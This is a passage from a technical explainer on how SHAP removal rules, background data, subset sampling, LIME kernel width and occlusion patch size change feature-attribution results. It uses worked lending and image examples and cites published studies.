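| Interventional | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})]$ | copied from background rows, whatever the present features are |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | only those that occur together with the present ones |

Many papers call the interventional rule "marginal" and the conditional rule "observational". For a function that multiplies its inputs, such as the shop's revenue, the single-baseline rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

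Lundberg and Lee presented these rules as successive approximations to one quantity. They defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, which is hard to compute. If the features are independent, it equals the interventional average. If the model is also linear, a single run with the absent features set to their means gives the same value. But Sarpong and Commey point out that the interventional and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent. Real features rarely are, so replacing the conditional expectation with the interventional average usually changes the quantity being estimated.

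### Two copies of one feature

Suppose the lender asks for income from both a payslip ($x_1$) and a tax return ($x_2$), and the two figures always match. Both are measured in thousands above or below the average, so their mean is zero. The model uses only the payslip figure: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For an applicant at (2, 2), the model outputs 2.

| Features present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
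|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| payslip | 2 | 2 |
| tax return | 0 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| **Scores** | **(2, 0)** | **(1, 1)** |

The two rules differ only when the tax return is present and the payslip is absent. The interventional rule fills in payslips from all applicants, and the average output is 0. The conditional rule uses only applicants whose tax return shows 2, and their payslips also show 2. Under the conditional rule, the tax return therefore gets half the credit, although the model never reads it.

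Both attributions are exact, and both sum to 2. When the correlation is weaker, the conditional scores lie between these two attributions. If the two incomes are normally distributed with the same spread and correlation $\rho$, the conditional scores are $(2-\rho, \rho)$, or (1.5, 0.5) when $\rho = 0.5$.

### True to the model

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to giving credit to a feature the model ignores. People often justify SHAP with a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies certain axioms for dividing a payoff. One of these, Dummy, gives zero to a player who contributes nothing. But the axioms apply to the payoff function $v$, not the model $f$. Under the conditional rule, the tax return changes $v$, so it gets credit without violating Dummy, even though the model ignores it. Each removal rule produces a different $v$, so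 each has its own unique Shapley values.

They also showed the effect on real data, with a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements on 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the measurements. The conditional rule still gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while the single-baseline rule gave them zero.

This can mislead someone checking a model for discrimination. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company that scores job applicants 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject". In its data, 90% of the applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. One model hires all men, and another hires only men who lift well. The table gives the attributions for a man who is a good lifter, with sex first and lifting second.

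| Removal rule and background | Model that hires all men | Model that requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.028, 0.472) |
| Interventional, actual applicants | (0.10, 0) | (0.05, 0.45) |
| Interventional, all four combinations equally likely | (0.50, 0) | (0.375, 0.375) |

The model that hires all men decides by sex alone, but its conditional scores make sex and lifting look equally important.

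Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, gave the interventional rule a causal justification. They distinguish a property of a person from the number that somebody enters into the program. A person with a higher tax return also has a higher payslip, but changing one number in the program leaves the others as they were. To learn how the inputs produce the output, we should therefore set the present inputs and draw the absent ones without conditioning on them. This requires knowing only that the program's inputs cause its output. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional expectation, although their approximation was right, and researchers who tried to approximate that expectation more closely were making SHAP worse.

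Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements. The interventional scores came closer to the reference, which was each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Because the interventional rule is designed to compute exactly that quantity for a linear model, the test shows how far the conditional scores depart from it but gives no independent reason to prefer the interventional rule.

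A loan experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, has a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten features with their means, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As they explain, that ranking starts with the feature that changes a linear model's output most when set to its mean. The experiment still suits its purpose, because a rejected applicant wants to know what would change this model's decision, and changing a feature the model ignores would have no effect.

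### True to the data

The interventional rule requires running the model on an applicant whose payslip shows 2 while the tax return shows −3, and no such applicant exists. The paper documenting *shapr* (2025), a package that computes conditional scores, argues that the model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance, so interventional scores can be misleading when features depend strongly on one another.

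A second model for the same lender, $f(x_1, x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$, shows how misleading interventional scores can be. Since the two incomes always match, this model gives every applicant the same output as the first model. However, the applicant's interventional scores change from (2, 0) to (22, −20), which suggests that a high income on the tax return counts heavily against her. Her conditional scores are still (1, 1). More generally, *InstaSHAP* (2025) states that the single-baseline and interventional rules overemphasise the model's algebraic structure at the expense of its statistical structure.

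A supporter of the interventional rule can reply that the two formulas are different models and would give different outputs if somebody entered mismatched incomes. That difference matters more to an engineer who expects typing errors or fraud than to an applicant, whose two figures will match.

Some people use a model to learn about the world and don't care about the model itself. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because the conditional rule also gives credit to omitted genes that are correlated with the ones the model uses. They then replaced the Lasso with an elastic net,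 which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the interventional rule could give those genes credit too. A researcher who prefers the interventional rule can therefore get some of the same benefit by changing the model.

Credit for unused features can also help to find proxies. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from the model but keeps features correlated with it, the conditional rule may still give the characteristic a score. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. They also found that body mass index got a score in a model of five-year mortality that didn't use it, and that the scores of the other features shrank. So the conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. The lender's payslip gets 2 if it is the only feature listed and 1 if the tax return is listed too.

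The conditional rule is much harder to compute, since it needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show a problem with estimating this distribution from matching rows in the training data. Suppose every one of a patient's measurements is unique, as often happens with continuous data. The first feature added then identifies the patient and gets the whole difference in output, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as matches. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes another way to approximate the distribution, calls the conditional version standard, so Janzing and colleagues did not settle the matter.

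Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of removal rule depends on the application, and the examples support this. The interventional rule suits questions about how the model uses its inputs, as in debugging or an audit for direct discrimination. The conditional rule suits questions about what can be learned about the output from the features in the population where the model operates. An analyst who isn't sure which rule to use can compute SHAP values with both, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for a fairness-auditing tool on four prediction tasks from US census data.

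SHAP values can also be based on causes in the world instead of causes inside the program. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) models how the other features would respond if somebody actually changed the present ones. If both income figures record the same salary, changing the tax return wouldn't change the payslip, and the scores are (2, 0). If payroll copied its figure from the tax return, changing the return would change the payslip, and the scores are (1, 1). *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends this causal version for explaining a wider system whose causes are known. It calls the version "interventional", a name most other papers use for Janzing and colleagues' rule.

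### Compared with whom?

The interventional rule lets the user choose the background data. The two interventional rows in the moving company's table use different backgrounds. For the model that hires all men, being a man has a SHAP value of 0.10 when the background is the actual applicants, because 90% of them are men and the average output is already 0.9. The value is 0.50 when all four combinations are equally likely. A feature value that is common in the background gets little credit, even if the model relies on it heavily.

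The lender's original model, $2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is years in the job, gave the applicant at (4, 2) a score of 19. Suppose the average approved applicant is at (5, 4) and scores 31.

| Background | Score for income | Score for job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, average (3, 3) | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Approved applicants, average (5, 4) | −2 | −10 | −12 |

Her income counts in her favour when she is compared with all applicants, but against her when she is compared with those who got a loan. The choice of background could therefore affect what the lender tells her. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that US creditors must give the "principal reasons" for turning down an application, and studies a bank's proposal to select those reasons by single-baseline Shapley values.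 If our lender reported every negative score, it would give her one reason using the first background and two using the second.

*Do not explain without context* (2021) computed SHAP values for a credit applicant who defaulted although the model's prediction for them was close to the median. It compared the applicant with all applicants, with those who had repaid and with those who had defaulted, and the importance of the variables changed with the comparison group. The SHAP values were similar for the first two groups, since most people in the data had repaid. Changing the background data may therefore make little difference if the new background contains mostly the same people.

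Even the approved applicants may be the wrong background for someone who wants to know how to get a loan. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that they may be very different from her, and that the question "why was I rejected when similar people were accepted?" needs a background of similar people. If the lender approves scores of 20 and above, an applicant with the same income and half a year more in the job gets 21.5 and is approved. Compared with that person, our applicant's SHAP values are 0 for income and −2.5 for time in the job.

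Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a related approach for features that nobody can change. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only features she can change. This baseline would be a poor choice for an auditor who suspects age discrimination, because it would hide any effect of age.

### Too few background rows

After the analyst chooses a background group, SHAP software usually uses a random sample from it. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. If years in the job have a standard deviation of 4 among all applicants, the mean of 100 random rows is typically off by 0.4 years. The lender's model multiplies years in the job by 5, so the job's score of −5 is typically off by 2 points. With 1,000 rows, the error is about 0.6 points.

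In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this error on intensive-care records. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 hospital admissions to predict which patients would die, and explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size between 100 and 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed all the SHAP values. They used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks that doesn't sample feature subsets, so the differences between runs came from the background alone.

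In theory, ten times as many rows should cut the variance to about a tenth. In their results, it fell by factors ranging from 5 (heart rate) to 23 (sodium). For age, it fell from 153 to 11. They computed the variance from absolute scores, so it doesn't capture changes in a feature's sign between runs.

They also ranked 21 variables by their total absolute scores across all the explained patients, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared the rankings from different background datasets.

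| Background rows | Same variables in each quarter (Jaccard) | Same neighbours in the ranking (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is higher here when rankings keep the same pairs of variables next to each other in the same order. With 100 rows, the ranking already showed roughly where a variable belonged, but even 1,000 rows didn't fix the exact order. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle. The study covers one data set and one network, so its figures are weak evidence of how many rows another model needs. In 2022 the SHAP documentation suggested 100 random rows, the smallest size in the test.

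If an analyst draws 100 background rows once and reuses them, the runs may agree with each other but share the same sampling error. Merrick and Taly show how to estimate this error from a single run. An interventional SHAP value is the average of single-baseline values, one for each background row, so the spread of those values gives a confidence interval for the average.

### Too few feature subsets

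Kernel SHAP has another source of randomness, because it fits its regression to a sample of feature subsets. A model with 15 features has 32,766 subsets besides the empty and the full one, and every subset needs a prediction for every background row. The regression predicts $v(S)$ from which features are present, and its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. For $M$ features, a subset of size $s$ has the weight

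$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With 15 features, Kernel SHAP gives a subset containing one feature 1,716 times as much weight as a subset containing seven. It gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore satisfies completeness however few subsets it samples. This means that checking completeness can't show whether it sampled too few, although the same check can show when Integrated Gradients used too few steps.

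For a linear model with a fixed background, the regression fits perfectly, so nearly any sample of subsets gives the exact scores. When features interact, the fit is imperfect and the coefficients depend on which subsets the algorithm drew.

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, traced this variation to the order in which the algorithm chooses subsets. They group the subsets into layers. Layer 1 contains those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP starts with layer 1 and completes a layer only if the budget allows it and the layer has enough weight. After that it samples at random from all the remaining layers. Their variant, ST-SHAP, keeps completing layers for as long as the budget lasts and samples only from the next one. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, the two divide the budget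 as follows:

| Layer | Subsets in layer | Kernel SHAP | ST-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 910 | part of a random 960 | 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | part of the same 960 | random 50 |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | part of the same 960 | 0 |

Kelodjou and colleagues compared the methods on eight data sets, including house prices, credit-card defaults and spam. They picked ten cases from each, explained every case 20 times with the same settings, and kept the four highest-scoring features from each run. They calculated their Jaccard measure by dividing the number of features that appear in all 20 lists by the number that appear in at least one.

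For one case from a data set on dry beans, the reported value for Kernel SHAP with 200 subsets is 0.74. This can't be the measure as defined, which is 1 when every run gives the same top four features. If even one run's list differs, at most three features are common to all the lists and at least five appear in some list, so the measure is at most 3/5, or 0.6. The figure may be an average over pairs of runs. In any case, the top four features varied between runs.

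ST-SHAP scored 1.0 whenever the budget covered complete layers exactly, because it then chose no subsets at random. For the house prices, with 13 features, those budgets were 26, 182 and 754 subsets. ST-SHAP was generally more stable at other budgets too, and its regression fitted the model's outputs about as well as Kernel SHAP's. Completing layers takes many more subsets as features are added. Three layers take 61,826 subsets for the spam data, which has 57 features, whereas Kelodjou and colleagues give the recommended budget for Kernel SHAP in 2023 as $2M + 2^{11}$, or 2,162 for the same data.

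Using only layer 1, ST-SHAP returns the same scores in every run, but they can differ from the exact SHAP values. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs and ignores a fourth, all four are 1, and the baseline is all zeros. The exact Shapley values are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), but layer 1 gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125), with a negative score for a feature the model doesn't use. Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 scores with exact SHAP values on five data sets. The average $R^2$ was at least 0.98 for the house prices, but only 0.02 for a random forest on the credit-card data, where 0 is no better than giving every feature the same score. They regard the layer-1 scores as a separate attribution method that estimates a different quantity. Anyone who reports these scores as SHAP values replaces a random error with a fixed one, which, unlike the random error, can't be detected by repeating the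 run.

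## How does the width of the neighbourhood change a LIME explanation?

Like Kernel SHAP, LIME fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input, but its weights depend on a kernel width that the user chooses. The linear model describes the original model's behaviour close to the input when the width is small, and its average behaviour over much of the data when the width is large. The same feature can therefore have a positive coefficient at one width and a negative coefficient at another.

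Take the model $f(x) = x^3 - x$ at $x = 0$. The curve has a slope of −1 there, stops falling at about 0.58 and then climbs more and more steeply. Draw samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, give them equal weights and fit a straight line. Its slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1.$$

The slope is −0.88 for $s = 0.2$ and +2 for $s = 1$. Each line is the best fit for its range, so more samples won't remove the difference. With 1,000 samples, the sampling error is typically about 0.01 for the first slope and 0.2 for the second, so each slope would keep its sign in almost every run.

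The average gradient over the same samples is also $3s^2 - 1$, because the derivative of the model is $3x^2 - 1$. For any smooth model, the slopes of the best linear fit equal the average gradient if the samples are normally distributed around the input. SmoothGrad computes that average (before taking any absolute values), so its noise level has the same effect here as the width of the neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) credit Agarwal and colleagues (2021) in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* with showing that LIME comes close to gradient-based methods when it uses the raw feature values. By default, however, LIME simplifies tabular features first.

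### How LIME explains a row of a table

Suppose LIME explains the lender's decision about one applicant. With the default settings, it goes through five steps:

1. It cuts each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training rows.
2. It creates 5,000 new rows. For each column of a new row, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
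3. It replaces each value with 1 if it lies in the same bin as the applicant's own value, and with 0 otherwise. A row with an income in her quarter and a job tenure in another becomes (1, 0).
4. It weights each row by its distance from the applicant, whose own simplified row is (1, 1). The squared distance is the number of zeros.
5. It fits a linear model to the zeros and ones by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients.

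A coefficient therefore shows how the model's output for rows in the applicant's bin compares with its output for other rows. Garreau and von Luxburg note that two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. In that case, the coefficients can't satisfy completeness for both. Like SHAP's interventional rule, LIME would create rows in which the payslip and the tax return disagree, because it draws every column independently.

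The bins can matter more than the width. Suppose a linear model uses a column whose values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the applicant's value is 1. With four bins, her value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other three bin means average −0.83, so her coefficient is the model's weight times the difference, 3.33. With five bins, her value falls in the bin from −2 to 2, which has a mean of 0. The other four bin means also average 0, so her coefficient is zero, however large the model's weight is. In a simulation with ten such columns, Garreau and von Luxburg found that going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

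### One width, several formulas

A kernel width is hard to interpret without its formula, and published formulas differ. The original LIME paper uses $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ the width. The LIME package uses the square root of that expression, $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020), which presents a method for choosing the width, uses $\exp(-D^2/\sigma)$.

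The difference is large enough to reverse the sign of the slope. For $x^3 - x$, with binning switched off and data that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, LIME draws samples from all of the data and gives the distant ones less weight. With the package's formula and a width of $\sigma$, the weighted samples act like equally weighted ones with variance $s^2 = \sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, so the slope turns positive at a width of 0.71. The package's default width for a single column is 0.75, which gives a positive slope.

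| Weight | Used by | Slope at width 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | the original LIME paper | −0.34 |
| $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$ | the LIME package | +0.08 |
| $\exp(-D^2/\sigma)$ | Visani and colleagues | −0.18 |

Sources also differ on the default width. In *lime tabular*, the package's source file for tables, it is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 2.37 for ten columns. Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which gives 2.74. Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), leaves out the square root, which gives 7.5. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, gives the R version's default as the square root alone, or 3.16. Anyone who reports a LIME explanation should therefore give the width as a number, the kernel formula and the software version.

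For binned tables, the package's default width hardly makes the explanation local. A new row that differs from the applicant in every column still gets 41% of the weight of one that matches her in all of them, however many columns there are. A typical row differs in three quarters of the columns and gets 51%.

### What happens at small widths

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. They report that the coefficients approach zero as the width does, can change sign at intermediate widths, and settle at fixed values when the width is large.

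Coefficients vanish at small widths more because of how they are estimated than because of the model. Suppose a linear model uses only one column. Without a penalty, the regression coefficient for that column is the mean output inside the applicant's bin minus the mean output outside it. This difference doesn't depend on the width, and Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for linear models doesn't contain the width either. So when a linear model's coefficients vanish at small widths, the reason can't be that there is nothing to explain.

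The coefficients vanish in practice because of the ridge penalty. The package sets the penalty constant to 1, which is negligible when 5,000 rows have weights near 1 but considerable once the kernel has shrunk those weights. The table shows this for ten columns with four bins each. For a linear model, the last column gives the average share of a coefficient that remains after the penalty.

| Kernel width | Weight of a row that differs in one column | Total weight of 5,000 rows | Share of coefficient left |
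|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.91 | 2,590 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 151 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7.3 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3% |

At a width of 0.1, a row that differs from the applicant's in one column has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the regression has practically no data apart from the applicant herself. This explains why LIME returned coefficients of zero at that width in *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022). A user could easily mistake those zeros for evidence that no feature matters.

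More samples would fix this, since the penalty stays at 1 while the total weight grows, but at a width of 0.5 it would take about five and a half million rows to get back to 97%. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty. They argue that ridge regression is meant for noisy data, and that LIME's data contain no noise because every output comes straight from the model. Without the penalty, though, the coefficients at small widths depend on the few rows that happen to land near the applicant, so they vary from run to run.

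### Why the sign can change

The sign change remains even with unlimited samples, as long as features interact. Suppose a lender's model treats income differently depending on job tenure. Having an income in the applicant's quarter raises the score by 1 point for people whose tenure is also in her quarter, and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. LIME has to summarise both effects in one coefficient for income. If $q$ is the weighted share of rows with a tenure in her quarter, that coefficient is

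$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}.$$

A width of 0.5 gives $q = 0.71$ and a coefficient of +0.42. At the default width for two columns, 1.06, the coefficient is −0.32, and it approaches −0.5 as the width grows. The applicant belongs to the group for whom this income is an advantage, but the default explanation gives it a negative coefficient. Most of the rows used for that explanation have a tenure unlike hers.

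Garreau and von Luxburg found such a change in a model trained on wine data. They ran LIME 100 times at each width they tested, with 1,000 samples per run, and plotted the coefficients of four features. One of the four changed sign as the width increased. They call this worrying because a feature with a large coefficient of the wrong sign may well be among the few that a user looks at.

If LIME measures distance between the original feature values instead of counting bins, the width can distort the explanation of even a linear model. *Explaining the Explainer* shows this for $10x_1 - 10x_2$ in a setting with ten features. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have the same influence on the model. At 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero while the first did not. The features that the model ignores had coefficients near zero throughout, so at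 0.53 a reader couldn't have told $x_2$ apart from them. The package's default distance, which counts bins, rules out this failure for linear models.

### What a wide kernel measures

As the width grows, all weights approach 1. For tabular data, each coefficient then becomes the model's average output for rows in the applicant's bin minus its average output for rows outside it. The coefficient therefore describes the whole data set and depends on the applicant only through her bin.

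Kopper shows how far the slope from a wide neighbourhood can be from the local one. He simulated a wavy relationship between a feature and a target, trained a random forest on it and explained one prediction at a point where the curve was falling. A width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve near that point. A width of 2 gave an average slope of +0.64, close to that of a single straight line through all of the data.

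In a second simulation, one of three features had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and a slope of 0 beyond it. LIME came close to the correct slope for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below 0.1 its estimates varied greatly between runs, and above 0.7 they drifted towards 2.5, the average of the two slopes. This range shrank when Kopper gave a feature three different slopes. When the model was linear everywhere, any width that wasn't too small gave nearly the same, correct coefficients. The width therefore matters most for complicated models, which are the ones people most need LIME to explain.

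### Can stability choose the width?

Researchers give different advice on choosing the width. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest large widths, which avoid the region where coefficients vanish or behave erratically, and they consider the default satisfactory. Kopper recommends the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. OptiLIME treats the choice as an optimisation problem, using two quantities that can be measured for any model.

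Visani and colleagues measure two properties of a LIME explanation, adherence and stability. Adherence is how closely the linear fit follows the model in the weighted neighbourhood. They measure it with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the fit reproduces. Stability is how well the explanation repeats when LIME runs again with the same settings. They measure it with two indices between 0 and 1. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistently each feature gets statistically equal coefficients. A high VSI with a low CSI would mean that repeated runs select the same features but often give them different coefficients.

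Visani and colleagues ran LIME at many widths on a curve with one feature. Adherence fell as the width increased, while the CSI rose. In OptiLIME, the user therefore sets a minimum $R^2$, and the algorithm searches for the largest width that still reaches it, which should give the most repeatable explanation.

They then applied the method to a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years from 79 features, trained on a health survey of 14,407 people. They set a target $R^2$ of 0.9 for two people. The second person needed a smaller width, probably because the model is less linear around that person, and the smaller width lowered both indices. An extra year of age added 3.56 points of risk for the first person, aged 65, and 0.79 for the second, aged 49. Visani and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how age affects the two people. But the coefficients come from neighbourhoods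 of different widths, which may explain some of the difference.

High repeatability shows only that the estimation error is small. The wide fit to $x^3 - x$ is repeatable too, but its slope has the wrong sign for anyone who wants to know what happens near 0. OptiLIME addresses this by requiring a minimum $R^2$, but that minimum is another setting to choose, and Visani and colleagues call 0.9 reasonable without deriving it from the problem. Kopper adds that a good local fit proves little by itself, because an extremely small neighbourhood contains almost nothing but the explained input, and many lines fit a single point.

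Nor does $R^2$ always fall as the width grows. For $x^3 - x$ with equally weighted samples, it is

$$R^2 = \frac{(3s^2-1)^2}{15s^4 - 6s^2 + 1}.$$

This starts near 1, drops to 0 at $s = 0.58$ and then climbs towards 0.6, because over a wide neighbourhood the curve roughly follows a rising line. A target of 0.5 has two solutions, $s = 0.43$ with a slope of −0.45 and $s = 1.35$ with a slope of +4.45. If the data are spread widely enough to allow both, a search for the largest acceptable width would pick the second, which is wrong for a local explanation. A target of 0.9 has only one solution, with a slope of −0.71.

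A user can avoid much of this by first deciding which changes matter. The applicant may want to know the effect of earning a few hundred more a month, while an auditor may care about differences across the whole range of incomes. The lender can then choose a width that covers those changes, using $R^2$ to check whether a linear model describes that range and the two indices to check whether LIME has estimated it precisely enough. A low $R^2$ at the width the applicant needs would mean that no single set of coefficients describes the model well there.

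### Reducing the noise

The random seed and the number of samples affect only the estimation error. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a fixed width, each of LIME's coefficients approaches a fixed value as the number of samples grows, and they advise taking as many samples as possible. Their guarantee is weak for widths below 1, where it requires an impractical number of samples for data with more than about ten columns.

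*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses the cause of the noise, which is that LIME samples widely and then gives most samples tiny weights. The kernel for simplified features is a product with one factor per feature, so the weights can be built into the sampling. In the example with ten columns and a width of 0.5, the algorithm would draw each value from the applicant's bin with a probability of 71% instead of 25%, and give every row a weight of 1. The total weight rises from 0.14 to 5,000, which makes the penalty negligible. With unlimited samples, the result is the same as LIME's, so this change reduces the estimation error without changing the estimand.

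Tan and colleagues also point out that LIME's altered copies are biased towards the reference, the values that stand in for removed parts, and this affects the estimand. If LIME greys out superpixels, every copy lies between the photograph and a grey image. A different fill would move all the copies in another direction and could change the explanation. GLIME therefore also allows sampling distributions centred on the input, such as normal noise, which need no reference. For smooth models, sampling with normal noise gives the average gradient that SmoothGrad computes. The user still has to choose the width of the noise, which determines the sign of the attribution on $x^3 - x$.

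*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) steadies the coefficients with prior knowledge, which may come from another explanation method. It uses Bayesian regression, which makes each coefficient a weighted average of a prior value and the value estimated from the samples. Ordinary LIME is the special case in which every prior value is zero, because its ridge penalty pulls coefficients towards zero in the same way. If the prior is as strong as that penalty, the samples get 65% of the weight at a width of 0.7 and 3% at 0.5 (last column of the table above).

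Zhao and colleagues report that their explanations are more consistent between runs and less sensitive to the kernel settings. Even a bad prior would have these effects, since a coefficient that gets 97% of its weight from the prior hardly changes with the samples or the width. If the prior comes from another attribution method, the explanation also depends on that method's baseline or removal rule. With more samples, the prior loses its influence and the coefficients again depend on the width, as they do in LIME.

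## How do patch size, fill and noise level change a saliency map?

LIME greys out parts of a photograph and measures how the model's output changes. Several other methods work in a similar way, and a formula from Bansal and colleagues describes the altered image in all of them:

$$\bar{x} = x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m .$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is the fill, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the fill's colour where it is 1. The mask and the fill are both part of the estimand because they determine how much of the picture changes and what it changes into.

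### Masks, blur and noise

Occlusion slides a square patch across the image. The score at each position is the model's output for the original image minus its output for the occluded one. A 29-pixel patch moved in steps of 3 pixels across a 224-pixel image gives 66 × 66 scores, which the software stretches to the size of the image.

Covering one patch at a time can miss an object that the model recognises from any of its parts. Suppose a tennis ball fills four patches of an image, and a classifier outputs 1 for "tennis ball" if at least one of them is uncovered and 0 otherwise. Covering a single patch doesn't change the output, so every patch gets a score of zero.

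RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many parts of a photograph at once. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) describe its steps in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. RISE draws a random 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, which softens the edges, and fades the hidden parts towards the average colour of the training images. It repeats this thousands of times. Each pixel's score is the model's average output over the altered copies, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each.

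If the masks hide each tile half the time, a tile of the ball scores 1, because the classifier always outputs 1 when that tile is visible. A background tile scores 15/16, because the masks hide the whole ball in one copy in 16. Only this difference of 1/16 distinguishes the ball from the background, and it depends on how much the masks hide. If they hide each tile 10% of the time, they hide the whole ball in only one copy in 10,000, and the difference falls to 0.0001. The share of the picture that the masks hide is therefore part of the perturbation range, just as patch size is in occlusion.

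Meaningful Perturbation, by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for the mask instead of drawing it at random. The fill is a blurred copy of the photograph, and in its basic form the method looks for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f(\bar{x}).$$

The first term penalises large masks, and the second penalises masks that leave the model confident in its class. The best mask blurs the smallest area needed to make the model lose confidence in its class, and this mask is the saliency map. The blur radius controls how much detail disappears. The model may still classify a slightly blurred dog as a dog, so if the radius is small, there can be no good mask to find.

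SmoothGrad has no mask or fill, so its perturbation range is simply the noise level.

### Patch size and object size

Bansal and colleagues tested patch size on two pictures of a tennis ball against an empty background. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, and the ball was 84 pixels wide in one and 19 in the other. With the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the output. With the small ball, the highlighted area grew with patch size and became larger than the ball.

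The highlighted region grows with the patch because a larger patch can cover the object from more positions. A 53-pixel patch overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 71 positions along each axis and hides it completely at 35 of them. If the fill matches the background, all 35 × 35 of those positions produce the same empty picture and get the same score. The map then shows a flat square almost twice as wide as the ball, and the user can't tell from the map how much of that width comes from the object and how much from the patch.

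Patch size also affects how large the scores are. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) used squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels to explain a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. Larger squares got higher scores because they altered more of the picture, so scores from different patch sizes aren't directly comparable. A large square could also cover both a narrow river and its banks, giving them a single score. Superpixels that followed the banks scored the river and banks separately, as did small squares. But small squares take much longer because each one needs its own run of the model. Covering a 512-pixel image without overlaps takes 4,096 squares of 8 pixels, compared with 16 squares of 128 pixels.

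### The SAM study

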